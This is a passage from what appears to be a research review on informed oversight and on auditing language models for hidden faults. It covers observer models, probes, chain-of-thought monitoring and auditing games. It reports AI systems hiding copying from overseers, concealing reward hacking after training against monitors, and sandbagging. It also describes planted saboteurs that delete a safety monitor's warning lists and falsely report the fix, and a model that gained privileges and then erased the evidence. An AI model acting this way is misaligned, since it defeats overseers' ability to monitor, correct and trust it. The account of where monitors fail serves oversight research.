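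For this to work, a report has to help the overseer recognise a whole class of actions. For example, a description of how the learner rewrites copied novels could expose every copy made that way, while the title of a copied novel exposes only one. Saunders expects such reports to be hard to train, since the learner gets a high reward for each kind of explanation only once. The learner may also be able to carry out a trick before it can explain it, and some tricks may have no explanation that generalises.

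The learner must also treat each action as a separate episode, which Saunders calls crucial. Over ten novels, hidden copying gets a total reward of 10 × 0.9 = 9, while revealing the copying once and then writing nine original novels gets 1.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.6. A learner that planned across episodes would therefore keep the copying hidden.

Saunders's scheme of rare but very large penalties can apply to reports too. In one version, Saunders lets the learner submit a report but forbids the report if another explanation would make the action look worse. The overseer tries random alternative explanations, or inspects a few random locations in a trace of the learner's memory.

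Inspecting memory this way works only if the evidence is somewhere the overseer would recognise it. The scheme also has side effects when the learner isn't sure whether its action is forbidden. In Saunders's example, a learner analyses an obscure blog post instead of writing about Shakespeare, because it might accidentally repeat one of the many existing books about him. Such a learner would also prefer actions whose faults, if any, are hardest to detect.

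Researchers could study these incentives on a small scale. Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* describes a learner that has to remove a sensitive fact, such as a person's age, from some data while changing the data as little as possible. The overseer gets a batch of the altered data, with the true ages for half of it, and tries to predict the other ages. The learner gets more reward the worse these predictions are, but it is also rewarded for hiding the ages in a form that its own small network can read.

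That small network would serve as the explanation, because an overseer could run it to see what the learner had hidden. The learner controls how honest the explanation is by choosing how much random noise to add to the copy it hands over. Saunders expected the learner to find encodings that it could read but the overseer could not, though he reported no results. This setup is convenient because the learner, unlike a language model, keeps its hidden knowledge in a separate network that it can hand over.

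### An observer inside the model

A method tested in 2026 resembles Christiano's separate gradients. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* gives the learner, Qwen3.6-27B, a second role in addition to its usual one as an assistant. In this second role, called the observer, it answers questions about the assistant in the third person. Both roles use the same weights, and the observer can use the activations that the assistant computed during the conversation. The observer's answers never enter the assistant's context. Training rewards the observer only for accuracy, so it gets no reward for making the assistant look good.

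The researchers needed questions whose answers they could check. For half of the first training set, they sampled five of the assistant's responses to each prompt and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a question about them, along with its answer. The observer saw only the prompt and had to answer the question. For the other half, they gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to speak like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the resulting behaviour without seeing the instruction.

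Reinforcement learning then taught the observer to reason about harder questions, such as how the assistant would respond to an edited prompt. Throughout, the researchers also trained the assistant to keep matching the original model's responses. Without this, updates to the shared weights could have changed the assistant that the observer was learning to describe.

The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour that it had not trained on. In one test, the assistant judges a moral dilemma after the user has given an opinion. When they asked neutrally whether someone was wrong not to tip when collecting food, the assistant said no in 14 of 15 samples, but it said yes in four of five samples when the user said that the person was wrong. A monitor sees only the conversation that includes the user's opinion, and has to determine whether the assistant would have reached a different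 conclusion without that opinion.

The other tests cover false answers given under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, false claims such as saying it has run code, and numerical estimates that shift when something irrelevant, such as a bet, depends on them.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training applied to the assistant role | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
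| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The observer's lead was largest on the moral dilemmas and the numerical estimates. Both involve questions about what the assistant would have done in other circumstances. Earlier tools had done no better on such questions than reading the transcript. The observer did slightly worse than the best alternative on false answers under pressure.

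These scores come from the probabilities each method assigned to the possible answers without reasoning first. When the methods reasoned and then stated a probability, the observer scored 0.823 and GLM-5.3, a much larger model that read only the transcript, scored 0.822. The researchers think most of the drop in the observer's score comes from stated probabilities being coarser than assigned ones.

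The last row of the table is the paper's evidence that sharing the assistant's weights helps. This evidence is weaker than the gap suggests, because both larger models did worse than an outside model that had received no such training, so the training may have worked badly on them. The observer also did worse than the activation oracle at predicting features of a response that the assistant had not yet written. The oracle was right 71 per cent of the time, the observer 63 per cent, and the assistant itself 58 per cent.

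Training the observer also made the assistant easier to monitor by other methods. Asking the new assistant directly gave an AUROC of 0.892, close to the observer's own score and up from 0.776. The researchers don't know why. The outside transcript monitor improved only from 0.828 to 0.848, so a change in the assistant's visible behaviour probably isn't the main reason.

The experiment used one model, which answered without written reasoning and had not been trained to pursue hidden goals. The test for cheating on code had only 40 examples. Since the observer learned from the assistant's visible behaviour, it may have learned only to predict that behaviour, without being able to report internal states that never show in the output.

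### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Privileged access, meaning a model's access to facts about itself that an outside model lacks, could explain the observer's lead. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for it by training one model to predict its own behaviour and then training a second model on the same facts about the first. The questions were about properties of a response that the model had not written out, such as its second character or whether a number would be even. Llama 3.1 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting its own behaviour than GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, was at predicting Llama's. The models struggled when the behaviour involved a long output, such as a story.

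*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. This was true even when the other models were stronger.

This kind of advantage could come from similarity, since a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that differences between two models could produce such results without any introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey, accepts that models are better at modelling themselves and attributes this to their access to their own learned abstractions. Lindsey doesn't think the results show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

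A model can be better at explaining another model's features when the two are similar. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the descriptions with existing labels. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9. But two close relatives of the 8B model scored about 77. Fitting a mapping between the 70B and 8B models' activations raised the 70B model's score to 74.1, so most of its disadvantage on this test came from the unfamiliar format of the activations. It still did much worse than the 8B model at describing whole activations.

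Even an overseer who only wants accurate answers may need to care whether a model's answers about itself come from introspection or from general knowledge of how AI models behave. General knowledge is likely to be least reliable for a model with an unusual habit, which is the model the overseer most needs to understand.

Without special training, models mostly describe themselves using general knowledge of this kind. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and compared the predictions with measured behaviour (*Strangers to Themselves*). The average correlation was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no relationship. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Predicting a model's behaviour from other models' answers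 about themselves gave 0.35.

Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

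*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests whether models can predict if an edit to a prompt will change their answer. In one case, GPT-5.5 predicted that adding a misleading statement to a maths problem would not change its answer, but the answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials. Reinforcement learning improved such predictions in three families of open models. The improvement didn't consistently depend on a model predicting its own behaviour, and a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could.

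Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*) argue that a process should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested whether models could tell their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. The models judged their own temperature no more accurately than that of other models.

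Even a task built from a model's activations may not require access to them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which Llama learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from its activations on short descriptions of people's actions. Classifiers that saw only the descriptions did at least as well as Llama. Singh and colleagues also studied models that can report when someone has altered their activations. These models often reported an alteration when the researchers had only given them a strange prompt, so they may notice that something is unusual without being able to tell what.

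A report can also be accurate in training without depending on the internal state it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning taught models to give reports that didn't depend on the internal signal they were meant to describe. Intervening on that signal during training reduced the problem. This would be harder to do with an intention to deceive, because a developer would first have to know how to produce that intention in the model.

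### Training the learner to be readable

A developer could also make the learner's activations easier to read and leave the reading to someone else. Dingeto does this with a method called RECAP. While the model trains, small linear classifiers called heads try to predict certain facts from the activations at one layer. The developer designates these facts in advance, and training adjusts the model and the heads together to reduce

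L = L_language + w·L_heads.

The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, the second is the heads' error, and w sets how much that error counts. In effect, the model has to keep information about the designated facts in a form that a linear reader can use.

Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The designated facts were whether each of 64 words had appeared in the recent text, which a program can check without human labels. After training, a new probe detected these words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 on a model trained without the heads.

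The language-modelling loss rose by about 0.01 nats, which means the model gave the correct token about 1 per cent less probability on average. This increase was too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words and a greater weight on the heads, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which means the model gave the correct token about 13 to 18 per cent less probability.

The test with a new probe is essential because the heads can appear to succeed when the method has failed. In one version with 512 words, the heads reduced their error by always outputting "absent", which is nearly always right for rare words, but the new probe could read nothing. Dingeto fixed this by giving the rare cases more weight.

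The readable facts were harder to put into words. When a verbalizer was trained on the new activations, 44 to 46 per cent of the words it named were correct, up from about 6 per cent without RECAP. The probe is therefore more useful as a check on the verbalizer. In one test, an adversary replaced true words in a description with false ones chosen to barely change the reconstruction score. The probe still distinguished true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

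All of this applies only to the designated facts, and RECAP gave the probe no advantage for other words. A developer would need labelled examples of copying to designate "this passage is copied", just as they would to train an ordinary probe. The facts also become harder to read within a few hundred steps of further training unless the developer keeps using the heads. A fact can also be easy to read without affecting what the model does. Dingeto warns that a model's computation could bypass the part of the activations that the probe reads.

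### Written reasoning as a report

The most widely used self-report is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. An overseer can use it as an auxiliary input without access to the model's activations. It can contain a plan, a doubt or a discovery that the answer leaves out. According to *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, monitors that read it can catch reward hacking that the model's actions alone don't reveal.

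The chain of thought can be part of how the model reaches its answer, unlike a report written afterwards. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how many successive steps it can compute before writing the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back as input to the first layer. If a model multiplies two long numbers this way, changing a partial product in the text will usually change the answer.

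A model may be able to answer an easier question without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may leave out what decided the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in prompts. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in their written reasoning less than half the time. An overseer can delete or edit the reasoning to find out whether the answer depends on it, but this doesn't reveal whether the answer also depends on something the reasoning never mentions. A learner that has memorised a novel could probably copy it without writing any reasoning about the source.

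In September 2026 OpenAI stated that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model.

Using the chain of thought to set rewards brings back Christiano's first difficulty. If the overseer lowers the reward whenever the reasoning reveals cheating, and does not reward the disclosure, λ is zero, so copying earns a reward of 0.9 if hidden and 0.3 if disclosed. Dingeto cites 2025 experiments by Baker and colleagues in which training against a chain-of-thought monitor led to concealed reward hacking instead of honesty.

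The researchers who trained the observer likewise advise against using its reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. A developer who follows this advice can use written reasoning and observers to monitor or audit a model, but not to give it better-informed rewards. Providing those rewards was the original purpose of informed oversight.

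## Do overseers who can see inside judge better than those who cannot?

A tool that reads activations correctly is useful to an overseer only if it leads to better judgements. Researchers usually test this with an auditing game. One team trains a fault, such as a secret objective, into a model, and auditors who don't know what the fault is have to find it. The auditors can be people or AI agents. Some are given white-box tools, which read or change the model's internals, while others have only black-box tools, which exchange text with it.

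Marks and colleagues ran the first large game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believes a reward model will score highly. A reward model scores the learner's answers during training, in place of the overseer. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the model first learned from invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. These included harmless preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why.

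*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of four human teams found the objective. The team that failed could only exchange text with the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success had depended crucially on the training data, where an auditor could simply find the documents about the Oxford study. The result therefore doesn't show that access to the weights explains the other teams' success.

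### The same game with AI auditors

Researchers can repeat such a game with different tools when AI agents play it, because an agent can start afresh each time, whereas a person knows the answer after playing once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden objective. They chose this auditor because it didn't know about the published game. Depending on the run, it could talk to the target, use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, or search the training data. To win, it had to do more than list odd habits and establish that the target knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models.

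MindStudio's *AI Auditing With vs Without NLAs*, a software vendor's account of the results, reports that without the training data, agents that relied on conversation won less than 3 per cent of the time, while agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 per cent. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate into a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. At a success rate of 13 per cent, ten independent audits would have about a 75 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer, but the overseer would still have to tell it from the wrong ones.

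The NLA gave no such advantage to agents that could search the pretraining documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA was nearly a distraction. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse because they searched that data first, and the NLA again helped them.

The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases. In earlier experiments, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's training data and failed with one trained without the invented documents.

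Two of the researchers' choices may have favoured the NLA. They trained it on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued. This change is reasonable when the agents have no training data to cite, but it mainly benefits agents with white-box tools.

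### Fifty-six models with planted faults

Testing these tools on a single model can't show how well they work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, training each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on impossible programming tests. Of the four models with each behaviour, two learned it from invented documents about the model and two from demonstrations. In each pair, one model learned not to confess by imitating evasive answers, and the other was also penalised for confessing.

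The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations.

White-box tools noticeably raised agents' average success rate only on models trained on documents and not penalised for confessing, from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the equivalent models trained on demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. On models penalised for confessing, agents with white-box tools did nearly 4 percentage points worse than agents without them. One of these tools pushes the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. It cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because models then often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed up these false leads.

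The best text tools did much better. The most successful one raised the success rate to 58 per cent. It uses a helper model to write many different openings, which the target continues as raw text, outside its role as an assistant. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the technique was no better than ordinary chat. The hardest models were those trained on demonstrations and penalised for confessing. No tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on these models.

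The agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. With the sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features related to AI governance and then asked about policy until the bias became clear. Access to internals helped, but the agent did slightly better with either of two text tools, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs. This model was also one of 12 that the researchers had set aside for developing their tools, so the tools may have suited it unusually well.

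No white-box tool helped with a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. One text tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour. Three of the five white-box tools read activations only from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered a behaviour that depends on who is asking.

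Sometimes a tool provided the right evidence and the agent failed to use it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. On the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Agents also failed to use text tools, never trying raw-text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A tool's low score may therefore be due as much to the agent as to the tool, and more capable agents might get more out of both kinds of tool.

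All 56 models have a planted fault, so the scoring does not penalize an agent that reports a fault in every model. In practice, an overseer who did that would not help anyone tell faulty models from sound ones.

### What auditors can catch from text

If a model doesn't hide its fault, an auditor may not need white-box tools. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. In one, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor deleted the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem fixed.

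A researcher then had two hours to judge the five models from the results, and classified them all correctly. The researcher put the probability of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model. The automated agent's own report and scores exposed only one saboteur. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but summaries and averages over thousands of transcripts obscured it. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

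An agent that Anthropic built for its Claude 4 assessment also needed only text to find seven of ten planted behaviours, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. But Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests.

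### Faults that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for strange behaviour in mostly real conversations instead of planting it. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function that returns random whole numbers. For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma claimed 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

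Each experiment of this kind provides a question with a measured answer, namely whether a given edit to the prompt would substantially change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,294 such questions about Gemma and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate the probability that the answer was yes. It always had the transcript, and in some conditions it could also use one of three white-box tools up to five times. They then repeated the test with two other models as the judge. These are the AUROC scores:

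| What the judge could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any judge's score, and two lowered Gemini's considerably. The tools didn't help with questions about Qwen3-8B either. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but it found no improvement.

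The judges paid attention to the tools, which sometimes helped and sometimes misled them. In one case, Gemma filled in the channel name "xqc" in a request about the streaming site Twitch because that name was the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. In another case, the descriptions correctly suggested that Gemma was repeating a memorised explanation of some code regardless of the context. Overall, the NLA made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that mattered and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that didn't.

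The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. A language model that checked the descriptions found the cause stated explicitly for only 3 of 479 edits that had an effect.

Planted faults can be easier to find because their traces look out of place. If a model has learned to keep the word "moon" secret, a sign of "moon" in its activations stands out when nothing in the prompt is about the moon. But the cause of Gemma's mistake was in the prompt, along with the other possible causes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave agents descriptions of how training on bad advice had changed a model's activations, and out-of-place traces may have helped those agents too.

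Karvonen and colleagues say white-box tools gave a clear advantage in earlier tests on models with planted faults. That matches the results for the models with secret words better than the results for the 56 models of *AuditBench*, where the advantage depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model.

The test is an imperfect substitute for the cases where an overseer would most want to look inside a model. Anyone who can run the edited prompt doesn't need to predict the result, and a complete investigation costs only one or two dollars, which is cheap for an audit but expensive for judging millions of actions in training. The test also excluded tools that change activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment. White-box tools are most valuable when no edit to the prompt can answer the question, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested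 affected a model's behaviour. The tools' failure on easier questions suggests they may fail on these too, but doesn't prove it.

### Facts the model doesn't report

Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on information that a model seems to have but can't or won't state when asked, such as a writer's native language. The native language helps predict the next word of an essay, so training to predict text rewards a model for representing it. But training as an assistant probably doesn't teach the model to report it.

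The study used 849 English essays by writers with nine different first languages, 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups, and 996 prose excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920. It excluded texts that revealed the answer. The NLA described Qwen3-8B's activations at four to eight points in each text.

Qwen answered more accurately from these descriptions than from the text, but Claude Opus 4.8 was even more accurate from the text alone. An overseer with access to Opus would therefore have little use for the descriptions.

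Any advantage from seeing inside a model would matter most to a developer auditing the most capable model in existence, who has no stronger model to read the text instead. These attributes wouldn't show whether that advantage exists, because Opus 4.8 can already infer them from text much better than Qwen can. Researchers would have to find other facts that the stronger model represents but can't reliably report.

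A second test is closer to an ordinary audit. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If it chose that option, an auditor would want to know whether the mark misled it or it would have made the same mistake anyway. The researchers checked by asking the last question again without the mark, and collected 438 cases of each kind. A language model then tried to distinguish the two kinds using NLA descriptions. Its score stopped improving after the first fifth of the NLA's training, and an improved version of the NLA did no better. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, which would also fit the results of Karvonen and colleagues.

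They also gave Qwen office tasks that it couldn't complete because a necessary tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of these passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". In transcripts without a made-up result, about 1 per cent of descriptions triggered a false alarm. An overseer could probably detect the fabrication by checking what the tools had returned. The descriptions add evidence that the model represented the result as fake, which would make an honest mistake less likely.

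### Audits before release

Developers also use white-box tools on new models before release, when nobody has planted a fault or knows the answer. Some published cases concern a model's motives, which are hard to establish from text.

In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. From the transcript, this could be deliberate deception. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and they mentioned deception only at the point where it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. An attribution graph confirmed that the model had computed the answer in advance. The graph is weaker evidence that the model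 had no plan to deceive, because it traced only the numbers.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the NLA made the model's behaviour look worse. The model was told not to use macros in a script, but used one anyway and added a variable stating that it hadn't. Anyone who read the script could see that this was false. The NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's text never mentioned one. Bazzani and Mossing describe a similar case from the same model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. An early version gained privileges it shouldn't have had and then removed the evidence, and the descriptions characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs also revealed apparent reasoning about a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

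NLAs may also change how much confidence a developer should have in a safety test, because a model's good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use if it suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them indicated that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. They counted more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never said in its text that it suspected a test. In ordinary coding sessions they counted two transcripts out of 50 (4 per cent), both about designing evaluations. On the blackmail test, however, the NLA indicated suspicion less often than the model's own text did, so a low NLA figure isn't good evidence that a model suspected nothing.

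Anthropic's researchers built the NLA and also carried out the published checks on these readings of Opus 4.6. Their strongest confirmation was for the model that answered English prompts in Russian, because they found training examples that fitted the explanation. No such evidence is available when the explanation is a motive. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards present most white-box findings with caveats about how far to trust them.

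Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether the researchers had needed the NLA to find their explanations. They described four of the published cases to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, leaving out the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. In every case, each model included the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. For the rigged calculation tool, both always guessed it first. This test may make guessing look easier than it was, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. An investigator would also have to find out which guess was right. An NLA might help with that, but it didn't help Opus 4.8 predict which edits would change Gemma's behaviour.

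### The comparisons side by side

The studies in this table measure different things, so the sizes of the differences aren't comparable from one row to the next.

| Study | Models and fault | Access compared | Difference found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | One model with a hidden objective | Text only, or also weights and training data | The text-only team failed; the three others succeeded |
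| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | A model with the same objective | Conversation, with or without an NLA | Under 3% without, 12–15% with, when agents had no training data (figures from MindStudio) |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 models, 14 hidden behaviours | Chat alone, or with white-box or text tools | White-box average between 7 points better and 4 worse than chat, depending on training; best text tool 22.5 points better |
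| Treutlein and colleagues | Three overt saboteurs, two benign models | Transcripts only | All five identified by a person with an automated agent; no white-box comparison |
| Blasi Núñez and colleagues | Three models trained on bad advice | Text only, or tools that compare activations | NLA better than the text-only baseline, but behind the best tools for comparing models |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Two models with natural faults | Transcript, with or without white-box tools | No improvement |
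| Bazzani and Mossing | One model, three attributes of a text or its author | Text, or NLA descriptions | Qwen3-8B better with descriptions; Opus 4.8 better still from text |

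## What stands in the way in practice?

The auditing experiments involved a few dozen models at most. An overseer of a widely used model has to handle far more text on a limited budget, while the developer keeps changing the model.

### Storing a day's activations

Qwen3-8B's activation record takes up about 295 kilobytes per token. A service that processed a billion tokens a day would produce about 295 terabytes of activations daily, compared with about 4 gigabytes of text. Saving the activations would mean writing 3.4 gigabytes per second continuously and storing about 108 petabytes a year.

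A developer rarely needs to store all of a model's activations. It can keep the text and the weights, and rerun any conversation that later looks suspicious to recompute them. Rerunning 1 per cent of a day's text takes at most about 1 per cent of that day's computation. However, the developer would have to keep every version of the model it had deployed, and it couldn't rerun conversations it had deleted.

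Another option is to store a random sample. A 1 per cent sample takes up about 3 terabytes a day, which is enough to study common behaviour but can easily miss rare behaviour. A billion tokens a day is a million runs of 1,000 tokens each. If one run in 10,000 is bad, there are 100 bad runs a day, and the sample has a 37 per cent chance of missing them all.

To stop a harmful action, the overseer has to read the activations while the model computes them. Kramár and colleagues show how an attention probe, which gives some tokens more weight than others, can do this without storing anything large. The probe computes a value v and a positive weight w from each token's activation, and its output is the weighted average of the values. It only has to remember the average so far, A, and the total weight so far, Z. When a new token arrives, the probe updates them:

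Z_new = Z + w and A_new = A + (w / Z_new)(v − A).

For example, suppose Z is 9 and A is 0.2, and the next token has a weight of 1 and a value of 3. Then Z becomes 10, and A becomes 0.2 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.48. The program can now discard the token's activation. A probe that keeps ten such averages stores 20 numbers, however long the text is.

Live probes record only the answers to questions chosen in advance. If the overseer thinks of a new question a month later, it has to run the model on the old text again, so it makes sense to keep the text as well.

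Training a probe requires reading the same activations many times. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving them to disk for a probe that reads one layer. Cunningham and colleagues, whose probe reads every layer, recompute them during training. Storing the activations of a model like Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 25 gigabytes for one layer and about 885 gigabytes for all 36.

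Probes are much harder to train on long prompts. When Kramár and colleagues included prompts of up to a million tokens, the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory and training cost 22 times as much. An attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 88 per cent of attacks in long prompts, while one trained on both missed 1.3 per cent. But their preferred probe, which had a better design, achieved most of this improvement without the extra cost. It missed 3 per cent after training on short prompts alone.

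### Which layers and tokens to read

An overseer can save computation by reading fewer layers and tokens, but may then miss what it is looking for. The best layer isn't always the one a reader was trained on, as Bazzani and Mossing found with secret words.

The choice of token can matter just as much. In the word arithmetic of Blasi Núñez and colleagues, the NLA's descriptions usually included the expected word when the activations came from the words themselves. A few tokens later, at the token that names the next speaker, the descriptions included none of the words for any of the four models. At the line break after that token, the expected word reappeared in 87 per cent of descriptions for Llama 3.3 70B, but rarely for the other three models.

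Different facts can also be readable at different tokens. In the models trained to keep a word secret, the tokens that revealed the word tended not to reveal that the model was concealing something. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that a short description may have room for only one dominant idea. They advise inspecting several positions before the user's message, because a word missing at one usually appears at another.

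That advice doesn't help with behaviour that develops over a long answer. The signs of reward hacking that Wilhelm and colleagues measured peaked at different stages in Llama and Qwen, and in Falcon the timing depended on the share of hacks in the training data.

An overseer with labelled examples can try every combination of layer and token position and keep the best. It then needs fresh examples to check that this combination didn't look informative just by luck. With 36 layers and 19 token positions there are 684 combinations, and if each has a 5 per cent chance of looking informative by luck, about 34 will. An overseer without labels can't tell which combination is best, so it has to spread its readings over several layers and tokens.

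### Readers that fit only one model

A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate, so it won't work on a model with a different width. Even if the widths match, the coordinates of two separately trained models don't mean the same things.

An overseer that is itself a language model also can't make sense of another model's activations until someone trains an adapter to convert them. The simplest adapter is a matrix. To fit it, a researcher runs both models on the same texts, records their activations at matching points, and uses regression to predict the overseer's activations from the other model's. Converting activations from a width of 4,096 to 8,192 takes a matrix of about 34 million numbers, which is small compared with either model.

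In experiments by Li and colleagues, a mapping of this kind helped Llama 3.1 70B explain the features of a smaller model from the same family, but two models from one family are a favourable case. The mapping is fitted by regression to predict what the overseer would represent, so it may drop any concept that the learner has and the overseer lacks. An overseer that relies on the mapping could then miss knowledge that only the learner has.

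Developers also change a model after training a reader for it. In October 2026, Blasi Núñez and colleagues reported how well an NLA works on fine-tuned versions of its original model. They measured the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 when the NLA rebuilds an activation perfectly. The table shows the FVE for the models with secret words, on neutral prompts and on prompts that asked for the word.

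| Original model | Shift in activations, prompts about the word | Change in FVE, prompts about the word | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

The shift measures how far fine-tuning moved the activations:

shift = (average squared distance between the two models' activations) / (variance of the original's activations on neutral prompts).

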